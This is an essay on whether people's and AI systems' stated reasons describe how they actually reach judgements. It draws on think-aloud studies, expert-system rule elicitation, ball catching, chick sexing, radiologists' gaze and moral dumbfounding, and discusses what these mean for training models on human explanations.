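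Suppose two people work out 17 × 45 while thinking aloud. One mutters "seven forty-fives, three fifteen, plus four fifty, seven sixty-five." The other mutters "twenty forty-fives, nine hundred, minus one thirty-five, seven sixty-five." An hour later, a friend asks each why they answered 765. Both might say they multiplied 45 by 7 and by 10 and added the results, because that is how people are taught to multiply. This justifies the answer well, but it is a false report of how the second person reached it.

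The mutterings are better evidence because the numbers 900 and 135 are not used in the school method, and someone who knew only the question and the answer could not have guessed that they would come up. For the same reason, Ericsson and Simon give more weight to a subgoal that someone mentions unprompted than to a "yes" when an experimenter asks whether they used it.

Ericsson and Simon argue that participants could not have answered most of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory of their thinking. Some questions came too long after the event. Others required participants to compare conditions, which they had no way to do, as Smith and Miller had already objected. Ericsson and Simon also point out a neglected detail of Maier's experiment with the two cords. Participants who did not mention the moving cord had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone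 who described several steps did mention it.

The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, we would expect a stocking shopper who thought aloud to remark on the knit or feel of each pair, but to mention position only if they had noticed it.

The theory is somewhat circular, because a failure to report a step can count as evidence that the step never reached short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that they need a model to interpret the same data that they use to test it. The theory's predictions about performance are easier to check.

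### Whether speaking changes performance

Early results mostly fitted the theory. In one study that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters. They solved as many problems as 20 silent people but took about 50% longer. In another experiment, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for each move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up, stating the reasons silently worked just as well, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather than from speaking.

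*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 review by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which pooled 94 studies and found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Wurgaft's team ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk.

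People who thought aloud found a solution 49% of the time, compared with 53% for the others on the same problems, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). They also took longer, averaging 125 seconds compared with 118. Both groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that talking didn't change how people searched for a solution. It may still have made them slightly less successful, and 60 people are too few to rule that out.

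Russo, Johnson and Stephens obtained less reassuring results in *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989). They gave 24 students four tasks: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing patterns in Raven's matrices, a picture-based reasoning test.

| Task | Accuracy predicted by the theory | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Typical time for a correct answer, silent / aloud |
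|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | might change | 14 points lower | 14.8 s / 15.9 s |
| Anagrams | no change | no reliable change | 14.2 s / 20.4 s |
| Gambles | no change | 20 points higher | 33.8 s / 41.2 s |
| Raven's matrices | might change | no reliable change | 35.8 s / 38.4 s |

The addition result is easy to explain, since talking competes with remembering the digits. The result for gambles is a problem for the theory. Students had to compare, for example, a 32% chance of $6.90 with a 54% chance of $4.30, which are worth about $2.21 and $2.32 on average. Russo and colleagues speculate that students with an audience did the tedious multiplication when they might otherwise have taken a shortcut. If so, the transcripts could accurately describe what the talkers did and still mislead us about how people choose when nobody is listening. Each figure rests on only six students, so the sizes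 of these effects are uncertain. Russo and colleagues advise including a silent group in every such study instead of relying on the theory.

They also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. On Raven's matrices, students who could see only their answers while reporting made 74% fewer statements than those who had talked while working. On addition, students who could see the original sums made more statements than those who had talked (13.3 per problem, against 10.1). Some of them had probably reworked parts of the sums and reported the new work, so even a report given seconds later can be a reconstruction.

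### Describing faces and explaining preferences

Putting something into words can also interfere with a later judgement, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Those who had first described the robber did 25% worse than those who had listed US states and capitals. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found a gap of 4% when people described the robber straight after the video, but 16% when they did so 20 minutes later. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* also found the effect with new materials. However, *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a face sometimes helps people recognise it.

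Ericsson (2002) contrasts these procedures with ones that let people express their thoughts freely. The distinction is fair, because a witness who composes a description of a remembered face is doing an extra task rather than voicing existing thoughts.

Asking people for reasons can change their preferences. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply gave ratings. The two groups had no reason to differ in taste, so the analysis probably changed the ratings. The changed ratings were not necessarily mistaken, since a student may just like sweeter jam than an expert does. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and both those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course made choices further from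 expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler argue that looking for reasons can draw attention to criteria that are poor guides to quality.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that such changes can happen when the reason that comes to mind goes against a person's existing attitude. For example, a person who enjoys a jam may find it easier to say that it is lumpy than to say what is good about it, and then rate it lower. "It's lumpy" may be a true account of the new rating. But anyone who collected the rating and the reason together would record a judgement that the person would not have made without being asked for a reason.

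These studies suggest that talking through puzzles and anagrams usually has little effect on people except to slow them down, but that talking can disrupt mental arithmetic that puts a heavy load on memory. Describing a face can make people worse at recognizing it. Asking people for reasons can improve their planning in a puzzle but make their preferences worse by expert standards.

### Explaining a frog's moves

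Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a system to explain a computer player's moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then over floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud about the game, collected 225 explained moves, and wrote rules that generated similar sentences. A neural network then learned to produce such a sentence from a move and the board before and after it. In 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map, the network's sentence matched the rule for that situation. This score measures how well a sentence suits the board and the move, not whether it gives the computer player's reason.

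For a second version, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network directly on over 2,000 moves that 60 players had explained. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and prompted the player to explain it. The researchers call this think-aloud data, but it is Level 3 by Ericsson and Simon's definitions, because players had to give a reason for something they had just done.

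The computer player that Ehsan and colleagues describe chooses moves very differently. It uses Q-learning to estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring in each situation, then picks the move with the highest estimate. These estimates did not influence what the 60 people said, and they weren't among the network's inputs. The network received the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.

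A broken agent that always moves up would make the same move as this one when the road is clear. The network would then get the same input and give the same explanation, perhaps that the path was clear and it was safe to go. The broken agent would also have moved up in front of a truck. The explanation justifies the move well for either agent, because anyone can check that the road was clear, but it doesn't show whether the agent responds to traffic.

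Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, and they explicitly say it need not reveal how the agent decided. Their user studies therefore did not measure whether rationales revealed the agent's decision process. In the first study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. One robot gave human-like reasons, one announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and since the moves were identical, they were rating the wording. One participant said that robot's explanations let them "get into" its mind.

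In a 2019 study, 128 people rated explanations on four scales: confidence in the character, resemblance to a human's explanation, adequacy as a justification, and whether the explanation helped them understand why the agent acted as it did. The network's explanations scored better than random ones from the dataset but worse than the best human ones. Human players had made all the moves in the videos, so a high score on the last scale could not mean that people had understood an agent's decision. Some participants judged explanations by whether they would have given the same reasons. A later review of the project, *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), describes its first phase as establishing "baseline plausibility", which is a good name for what such ratings measure.

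Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. In a further comparison, Ehsan and colleagues trained one version of the network on a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which was enough for a Q-learning agent to play well, and another on the whole board. Participants were more confident in the whole-board explanations by 48 to 15, and preferred them by 46 to 17 for a robot that had just made a mistake. But if the agent saw only the window, those explanations could mention a truck it could not detect.

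One participant preferred the detailed explanations because they would let people find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning. This would work only if the explanations described the robot's own reasoning. If they gave a human's reasons instead, someone could spend a long time trying to fix a step the robot never took.

### Transcripts in recent AI research

The think-aloud method fell out of favour in psychology partly because analysing transcripts is slow. Wurgaft and colleagues had language models convert each transcript into a map of the arithmetic steps the person had tried. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, processed nearly 5,000 transcripts in under two hours for $74. The researchers estimate that human coders would have taken 816 hours. The models agreed with human coders somewhat less than the humans agreed with each other.

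Players solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the rest, and 47% of those who failed on a division problem never mentioned dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from the maps that many never considered it. This is plausible, but a transcript is better evidence of what someone thought than of what they didn't think. Although software reminded quiet players to speak, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

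Other researchers compare human transcripts with text from language models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts from 236 people thinking aloud about 30 problems, and 15 models' answers to the same problems. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue the spoken thoughts of students using tutoring software, and found the model's continuations overly coherent, verbose and confident. Replacing recordings with such text would remove many of the hesitations and false starts that make real transcripts informative.

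"Thinking aloud" can also refer to just a style of speech. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes voice assistants that talk through harder requests and were trained on responses prepared with written prompts to a language model. A model trained this way learns how thinking aloud should sound from responses that need not record anyone's actual thoughts.

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, can be trained with little human-written reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, with no human solutions to imitate. Its researchers argued that human examples might even limit a model. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so they first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand examples of readable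 reasoning, some of which were R1-Zero outputs edited by people.

Rewarding a model for its answers removes the pressure to sound like a person, but doesn't train it to describe its computation accurately. A model that writes "900 minus 135" gets the reward for answering 765 whether or not the subtraction played any part in producing that answer.

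## Experts who cannot state the rules they use

If practice reduces the number of steps a person can put into words, experts may have less to report than beginners. This became a practical problem in the 1970s for builders of expert systems, programs that give advice by applying a specialist's rules. *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared asking specialists for their rules with having a program work them out from diagnosed cases.

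### Rules for diagnosing soybean diseases

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gives results for two sets of diagnostic rules on 340 cases. The rules had to distinguish 15 soybean diseases using facts such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. For one set, plant pathologists described how they made diagnoses, and the researchers translated the descriptions into formal rules. A program produced the other set to fit a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Either set could produce several possible diagnoses for one plant.

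| | Pathologists' rules | Program's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses per case | 2.9 | 2.6 |

In a quarter of the cases, the pathologists' rules put the right disease on the list but not at the top. The rules divided the signs of each disease into main and supporting ones, and to rank the diseases, the researchers gave the main signs 80% of the weight and the supporting signs 20%. A plant might have all the main signs of one disease and none of its supporting signs, but three of the four main signs of another and all of its supporting signs. Both diseases would then score 0.8, and a small change in the weights would determine which ranked first. Some of the errors may therefore come from the researchers' choice of weights, not from what the pathologists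 told them.

At least one of the pathologists' rules looks wrong in itself. In a 1991 note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*, Marion Edwards points out that the rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall. In a data file from Michalski, only one of the 17 cases of this disease had below-normal rainfall, and ten had above-normal. The expert may have been mistaken, or someone may have written "<" instead of ">".

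A more basic limit is that the experiment tested whether the rules gave the right diagnosis, not whether they described how the pathologists reached theirs. Suppose a pathologist given only the facts the rules used would also have been right 72% of the time and made the same mistakes. The rules would then describe that pathologist's method accurately, even though the method was often wrong. To test whether rules describe a person's method, researchers would have to compare the diagnoses the rules give with that person's own.

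Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, tested how well 14 business students could state the rules they used to grade lecturers. Each student graded about 95 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, based on four qualities such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The students then wrote rules describing how they had graded. These rules predicted the students' own grades with a mean squared error of 1.27. Neural networks trained on 70% of a student's grades predicted the rest with an error of 0.32, and did better than the written rules for every student.

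The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so giving every lecturer the average grade would have produced an error of about 0.98. On average, the students' own rules produced a larger error. But each student wrote only about 13 rules to cover 625 possible lecturers, and could not revise them after seeing the errors, so some rules were probably incomplete rather than false. The renters in the home studies did much better, but they only had to say how much each attribute had mattered to them.

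### Interviewing experts

Stefik and Conway (1982) wrote in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* that builders of expert systems usually assumed that the knowledge they needed existed and that they could find an expert who could put it into words. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring this knowledge among the field's important problems, and people soon began calling it a bottleneck.

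Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, judged that after nearly ten years, no more than about ten expert systems were earning money. Experts were surprisingly confident that they could state their rules, but tests at Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh suggested that the more complex a skill was, the less of it they could put into words. Michie preferred to have programs learn from examples, as apprentices do. He had an interest in this conclusion, since his laboratory had developed commercial software that learned from examples. D'Agapeyeff, writing from a company that built expert systems, suggested in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that getting knowledge out of experts could be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the subject.

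Michie also found that experts could easily say which measurements were relevant, though they often included some that turned out to be unnecessary. A learning program needs this help because it can't use a measurement that nobody has recorded. Ben-David and Mandel point out that the soybean program also started with some knowledge supplied by experts, so its success doesn't show what a program can learn from examples alone.

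Michie describes an earlier version of the soybean comparison, with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. The rules of Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, were right 83% of the time, while the program's rules made one mistake. Jacobsen then worked with the computer to improve his rules and reached 93%. His first rules were therefore not the best he could produce, although he may have learned something new from the errors rather than uncovered what he already knew. He eventually adopted the program's rules for his own reference. Anyone who interviewed him after that might have heard excellent rules that did not describe how he had diagnosed plants before.

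### Catching a ball

Catching a ball is a better test of whether people can report the rule they use, because researchers have a well-supported theory of what the rule is. Suppose someone throws a ball straight at a catcher, from the catcher's eye level, and it will reach the catcher's eye after T seconds. If it travels towards the catcher at a constant speed v and air resistance is negligible, then after t seconds it is v(T − t) away and (g/2)t(T − t) above eye level, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the height by the distance gives

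tan α = gt / 2v,

where α is the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal. The tangent grows at a steady rate, so the angle keeps increasing until the catch, though more and more slowly.

If a ball is thrown from 8 metres away and takes one second to arrive, the catcher looks up at it at an angle of 17° when it is at its highest point. A tenth of a second before the catch, the ball is only 44 cm above eye level, but it is also only 80 cm away, so the angle has grown to 29°. If the ball is going to land in front of the catcher, the angle eventually starts to fall, and the catcher should run forward. If the ball is going overhead, the angle grows faster and faster, and the catcher should run back. Studies found that people running to catch balls choose their speed so that the angle keeps rising, but at a decreasing rate.

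Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they knew which way to move to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics student who worked it out on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others credited experience, and the rest said they judged where the ball reached its highest point, which a catcher standing in line with the throw can't see.

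In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls on five paths. Their accuracy was as high as 98% for some paths, but only 28% for a ball caught at eye level. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. The students were about equally confident in all their answers, and those who played for their university or region did no better than the rest.

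In the third experiment, nine students paid attention to their gaze while catching balls, and immediately after each throw they picked a description of what their gaze had done. On the catch closest to eye level, only one picked the right description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, which is nearly right because the rise does slow down. The other two said it had dropped sharply at the end, although video showed it rising throughout.

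People may control something other than the angle of their gaze. Reed and colleagues reply that this other variable would have to be so closely related to the angle that anyone aware of it could easily work out whether their gaze was rising.

The correct answers may not have come from introspection either. Reed and colleagues suggest that people reason that the ball goes up and down, so their gaze must too. This is right for a ball that lands in front of them but wrong for one caught at eye level. The readers of the job file made the same kind of mistake when they relied on a theory that worked for intelligence but not for liking.

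Reed and colleagues also describe a neural network that took the changing angle as input and learned to catch by the same rule as people. If engineers trained this network to explain itself in the words of human catchers, it would often cite the highest point of the ball's flight. That explanation would be wrong about how both the network and the people catch.

### Sexing chicks

Commercial hatcheries need to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy, by looking at a pinhead-sized structure called the bead. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

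For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important region in 18 photographs. By comparing the circled regions, they found that the genital bead bulged outwards in males but was flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was diagnostic. Some sexers had described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they already had words for part of the rule. But none of the five professionals in the study remembered seeing a simple diagram like the sketch in training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check the results, and they said that they matched what they saw to a large number of "types".

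Biederman and Shiffrar gave novices about a minute of written instruction on where to look and which shapes to look for when sexing chicks from photographs. The novices' accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while five professional chick sexers scored 72% on the same pictures. Other novices, who took the test twice without instruction, went from 59% to 54%. These results don't show that a minute of reading can replace years of practice, because the pictures showed many rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live bird can press on the genital bead to see its shape more clearly.

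The instructed novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from .21 before the instruction to .82 after it. This is good evidence that the professionals relied on the shape of the bead, but it doesn't show that they followed the rule. Someone who compares a bead with hundreds of remembered examples would also struggle when a photograph makes a concave bead look convex.

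The rule therefore explains the task well, whether or not it describes what happens in a sexer's head. Carlson showed the researchers where to look, and they worked out the rest by studying the pictures.

### Radiologists' gaze and written reasons

Eye-tracking can record where experts look without asking them. Mehta (2026), in *RadAI*, notes that radiologists' search strategies remain largely implicit, but that replaying an expert's gaze over a chest X-ray has helped novices find abnormalities. Recorded gaze is evidence of what a radiologist looked at, but not of what they concluded from it or whether it affected the diagnosis.

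*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze can also help train models. Five radiologists and three trainees repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays. The researchers blacked out the parts a reader had not looked at, trained image-recognition networks on the masked images, and then trained the final layer on ordinary X-rays. They measured how well the networks graded lung disease from normal to severe using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

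Gaze from a single reader raised the average score by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Pooling the three trainees' gaze raised it by 5.9 points, pooling the five radiologists' gaze raised it by 5.4, and pooling all eight readers' gaze raised it by 7.5. The trainees' gaze was therefore at least as useful as the radiologists'. The gains depended on the type of network and the source of the X-rays. Two transformers gained nothing or got worse. Pooled gaze improved another measure of accuracy by 2 to 4 points on one outside dataset but made no significant difference on a second.

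Adding readers also added training images, from about 700 with one reader to 5,685 with all eight, so the benefit may not come from combining different experts. The main comparison included only networks trained without gaze or with real gaze. Training other networks with randomly placed black areas would help show whether it matters where the radiologists looked.

Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, trained a model called GazeX to follow the gaze of five radiologists before it learned to write reports and answer questions. It answered 65% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, more than the other models in the comparison. Those models also differed from GazeX in ways other than gaze training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gaze data helped. GazeX also outputs an inspection path and marks the regions linked to its findings, which helps a doctor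 check the diagnosis. But a model trained to reproduce human gaze could produce a convincing path that had little effect on its answer. Researchers could test this by blacking out a region on the path and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

Experts' written reasons can also improve medical models. In *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), experts annotated 12,000 medical images with reasoning steps tied to marked regions. Models trained on these annotations were more robust and better at linking their reasoning to the right parts of an image. *OpenMedReason* (2026) drew its reasoning examples from scientific text written by people, and training on them improved results across 14 medical benchmarks. It warns that reasoning written by another model carries over that model's tendencies. But scientific text is written to inform readers and may not record how anyone reached a diagnosis.

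*MedCLM* (2025) trained a model on reasons that software generated from datasets labelling abnormalities in images, rather than on clinicians' accounts. The training still improved the model's answers and reports. Better diagnoses after training on experts' reasons are therefore not evidence that those reasons describe how the experts think.

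## Reasons given for moral judgements

The researchers who collected rules from plant pathologists could check those rules against correct diagnoses. Moral judgements have no agreed correct answers, so psychologists test a moral reason by arguing against it to see whether the person changes their verdict, or by comparing it with the same person's verdicts on similar cases.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg assessed children's moral development by the reasons they gave for their judgements. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) point out in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* that this approach assumes people reach their judgements by reasoning from the principles they state. Developers who train a model on moral judgements and the reasons given for them make the same assumption if they expect the reasons to explain the judgements.

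### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students. In one story, a brother and sister have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. The researchers wrote both stories to rule out the usual objection that someone gets hurt. For comparison, they asked whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

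After each verdict, the interviewer asked for reasons and argued against them. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. The other 68% still condemned it, and many said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Students said such things far less often about Heinz. The researchers used the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding to a judgement without being able to explain it.

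The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that moral judgements arise as quick, automatic intuitions, and that people reason mainly to justify them afterwards. In an interview with Sommers (2005), he said that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

If a student drops a reason but keeps the verdict, the experiment shows only that the verdict did not depend on that reason alone. For example, someone who objects to incest because of inbreeding and because it damages families can drop the first objection without changing their verdict, even if both influenced it.

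"I just know it's wrong" is a poor justification but, if Haidt is right, a more accurate report of how the judgement was made than the earlier remark about inbreeding. Anyone building a dataset of moral explanations would probably keep the remark about inbreeding and discard the other answer.

### Did the students have reasons?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that people who seem dumbfounded usually have reasons, but stop stating them under pressure from the interviewer. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged 25.

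The researchers then ran a similar interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' actions. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they picked from a list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction, most students said they had felt pressured, or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

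In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the siblings had done no harm and also believed that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody gets hurt. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been describing the social norm. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53, which the researchers note is not significantly more than zero. This test is odd because a single genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding exists. The 53 also include 39 students who did not hold both beliefs and so could not have counted as dumbfounded.

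A larger problem is that having a reason for a verdict doesn't show that the reason caused it. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues give the example of Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. A friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but had already decided without it. Similarly, the students may have judged the act wrong first and expected the siblings to suffer as a result. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the students still sincerely believed there would be harm.

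McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies in which people could choose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". They first excluded everyone who agreed with a principle that would condemn the siblings, as Royzman and colleagues had done. They then excluded only those who had also mentioned the principle in their own words. In the second and third studies, a principle about harm counted only if people also applied it consistently to other cases.

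| Participants | Dumbfounded, excluding anyone who agreed with a principle | Dumbfounded, with stricter evidence that the principle mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 |
| 111 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 73 |
| 502 | 9 of 84 | 69 of 345 |

The stricter criteria seem fairer in one respect, because in the largest study, 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had also agreed with one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned it. However, survey participants were told that the siblings had harmed no one just before they were asked how the act could be wrong, which may have discouraged them from mentioning harm, as the interviews did. Some may also have chosen "I can't think of a reason" to avoid having to write one. Dumbfounding probably occurs in a minority of people, and most people who condemn the siblings offer a reason.

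For training data, the results of the consistency test are more worrying than the rate of dumbfounding. In the second study, only one of 111 people applied the harm principle consistently when asked about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. The other 110 may have had a narrower principle in mind, since hardly anyone believes that every activity that could hurt someone is wrong, so their inconsistency doesn't show that they were confabulating. But if a model learned the reason "because someone could get hurt", that reason would poorly predict what the same people think of boxing.

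People's ability to give reasons also depends on the question and where they live. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying a judgement of a person's character than a judgement of a harmless but offensive act. Some of those who condemn the siblings may be judging what sort of people would do such a thing, and then struggle because the interviewer asks about the act. The story about incest dumbfounds Western participants most reliably. In *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the story about cannibalism was the most effective in China, and a dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to save others was the most effective in India, the Middle East and North Africa.

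### Three principles and how many people could state them

Cushman and colleagues took a different approach, and first established what people's verdicts depended on. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In several of them, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a man on a footbridge may die:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar, which slows it down.
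- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling in front of the boxcar, but doesn't.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track, but the lever also drops the man onto that track.
- Frank pushes the man in front of the boxcar.

Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Comparing Evan with Dennis tests the intention principle, that using harm as a means to a goal is worse than causing it as a side effect. Comparing Evan with Frank tests the contact principle, that harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without contact.

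The 332 participants rated how permissible each action was, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Their average ratings followed the principles in all 18 pairs, although one difference was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers then showed participants some of the pairs in which their own ratings had followed the principle, reminded them which action they had judged more permissible, and asked why. Some answers fit more than one row of this table:

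| Answer | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason that could explain both verdicts | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that could not explain them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed to have made a mistake, or cited facts that were not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

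The same people, answering the same kind of question, could therefore usually explain their verdicts when the principle was about action but usually couldn't when it was about intention. Because people's access to their reasons varies between moral principles, a developer would have to ask of each principle whether people can report using it.

The failures are more informative than the successes. Unlike the readers of the job file, the people who failed had both versions in front of them, and they still couldn't find the difference that mattered. The 81% who succeeded may just have compared the two texts. A stranger who saw both texts and knew which verdict was harsher could have spotted that Evan acts and Jeff doesn't, so these answers don't pass the observer test. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

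Some of the failures may also come from people who had no principle to report. Suppose that 30 of 100 people rate the intended harm as worse, 20 rate it as better and 50 rate the two the same. If the 20 were answering carelessly, about 20 of the 30 probably were too, and "I must have clicked the wrong button" would be true of them. This is a concern for the intention principle, which moved ratings by half a point or less in five of its six pairs. But the three principles still differed after the researchers accounted for the size of these effects, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all the failures.

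The answers about contact show how a report of the process behind a judgement can differ from a justification for it. One participant admitted to having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this view was hard to justify. This may accurately describe what caused the judgement, even though the participant no longer thinks it a good reason. A form that asked "Why is this wrong?" would not let the participant report the cause without appearing to endorse it as a reason.

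Even the intention principle may describe the pattern in people's verdicts without describing how they reach them. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, influence moral verdicts through non-moral judgements. For example, people might think Evan caused the death more directly than Jeff did, and condemn him for that.

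### Two cases with the same reasons

Suppose gas is leaking into a room where five workers are trapped. In the first case, Nina can pull a lever that vents the gas into a corridor, where it will kill another worker. In the second, she can pull a lever that drops another worker into the leaking pipe. The worker's body stops the leak, but the worker dies. In both cases, pulling the lever kills one person and saves five, and Nina touches no one.

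A company trains a model on many human verdicts about stories like these. Most people accept what Nina does in the first case and explain that it saves five lives. Most condemn what she does in the second and explain that she kills an innocent person. The model learns to give the same verdicts and the same reasons.

Both reasons are true in both cases. Someone who reads only the model's explanation of the second case, that killing an innocent person is wrong, would expect the model to condemn Nina in the first case too. Someone who reads only its explanation of the first case would expect it to accept what was done in the second. Both predictions are wrong, although each explanation sounds sensible by itself.

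Imitation training does nothing to prevent this, because a model can do very well by learning which reasons go with which verdicts, even if it couldn't have worked out the verdicts from those reasons. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, because only about a third of the answers in the 2006 study could explain the difference between two such verdicts, even though the participants were looking at both stories. An annotator who sees one story at a time has even less cause to mention what distinguishes it from another.

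The company could rewrite the explanations using the principle that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. These explanations would predict the human verdicts better, but they still might not be true of the model, which could have learned to condemn any story in which somebody falls. To find out, the company would have to change one feature of a story at a time, as Cushman and colleagues did.

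### Reasons as arguments and commitments

Some researchers think causal accuracy is the wrong standard for judging such reasons. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to persuade others and to justify themselves. On their view, giving a reason also commits the speaker to a moral standard. If you say that you condemned Nina because she killed an innocent person, others can hold you to that standard next time. They think this commitment matters much more than whether the thought caused your verdict.

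In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Fiery Cushman defends made-up reasons on different grounds. Instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to act sensibly without any reasoning. When people later invent beliefs and goals that would have made the action rational, they misdescribe why they acted, but they can turn what was useful in the instinct, habit or norm into something they can reason with. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people's choices more sensitive to moral norms. A reason invented to explain one judgement may therefore influence later ones, even though it played no part in the first.

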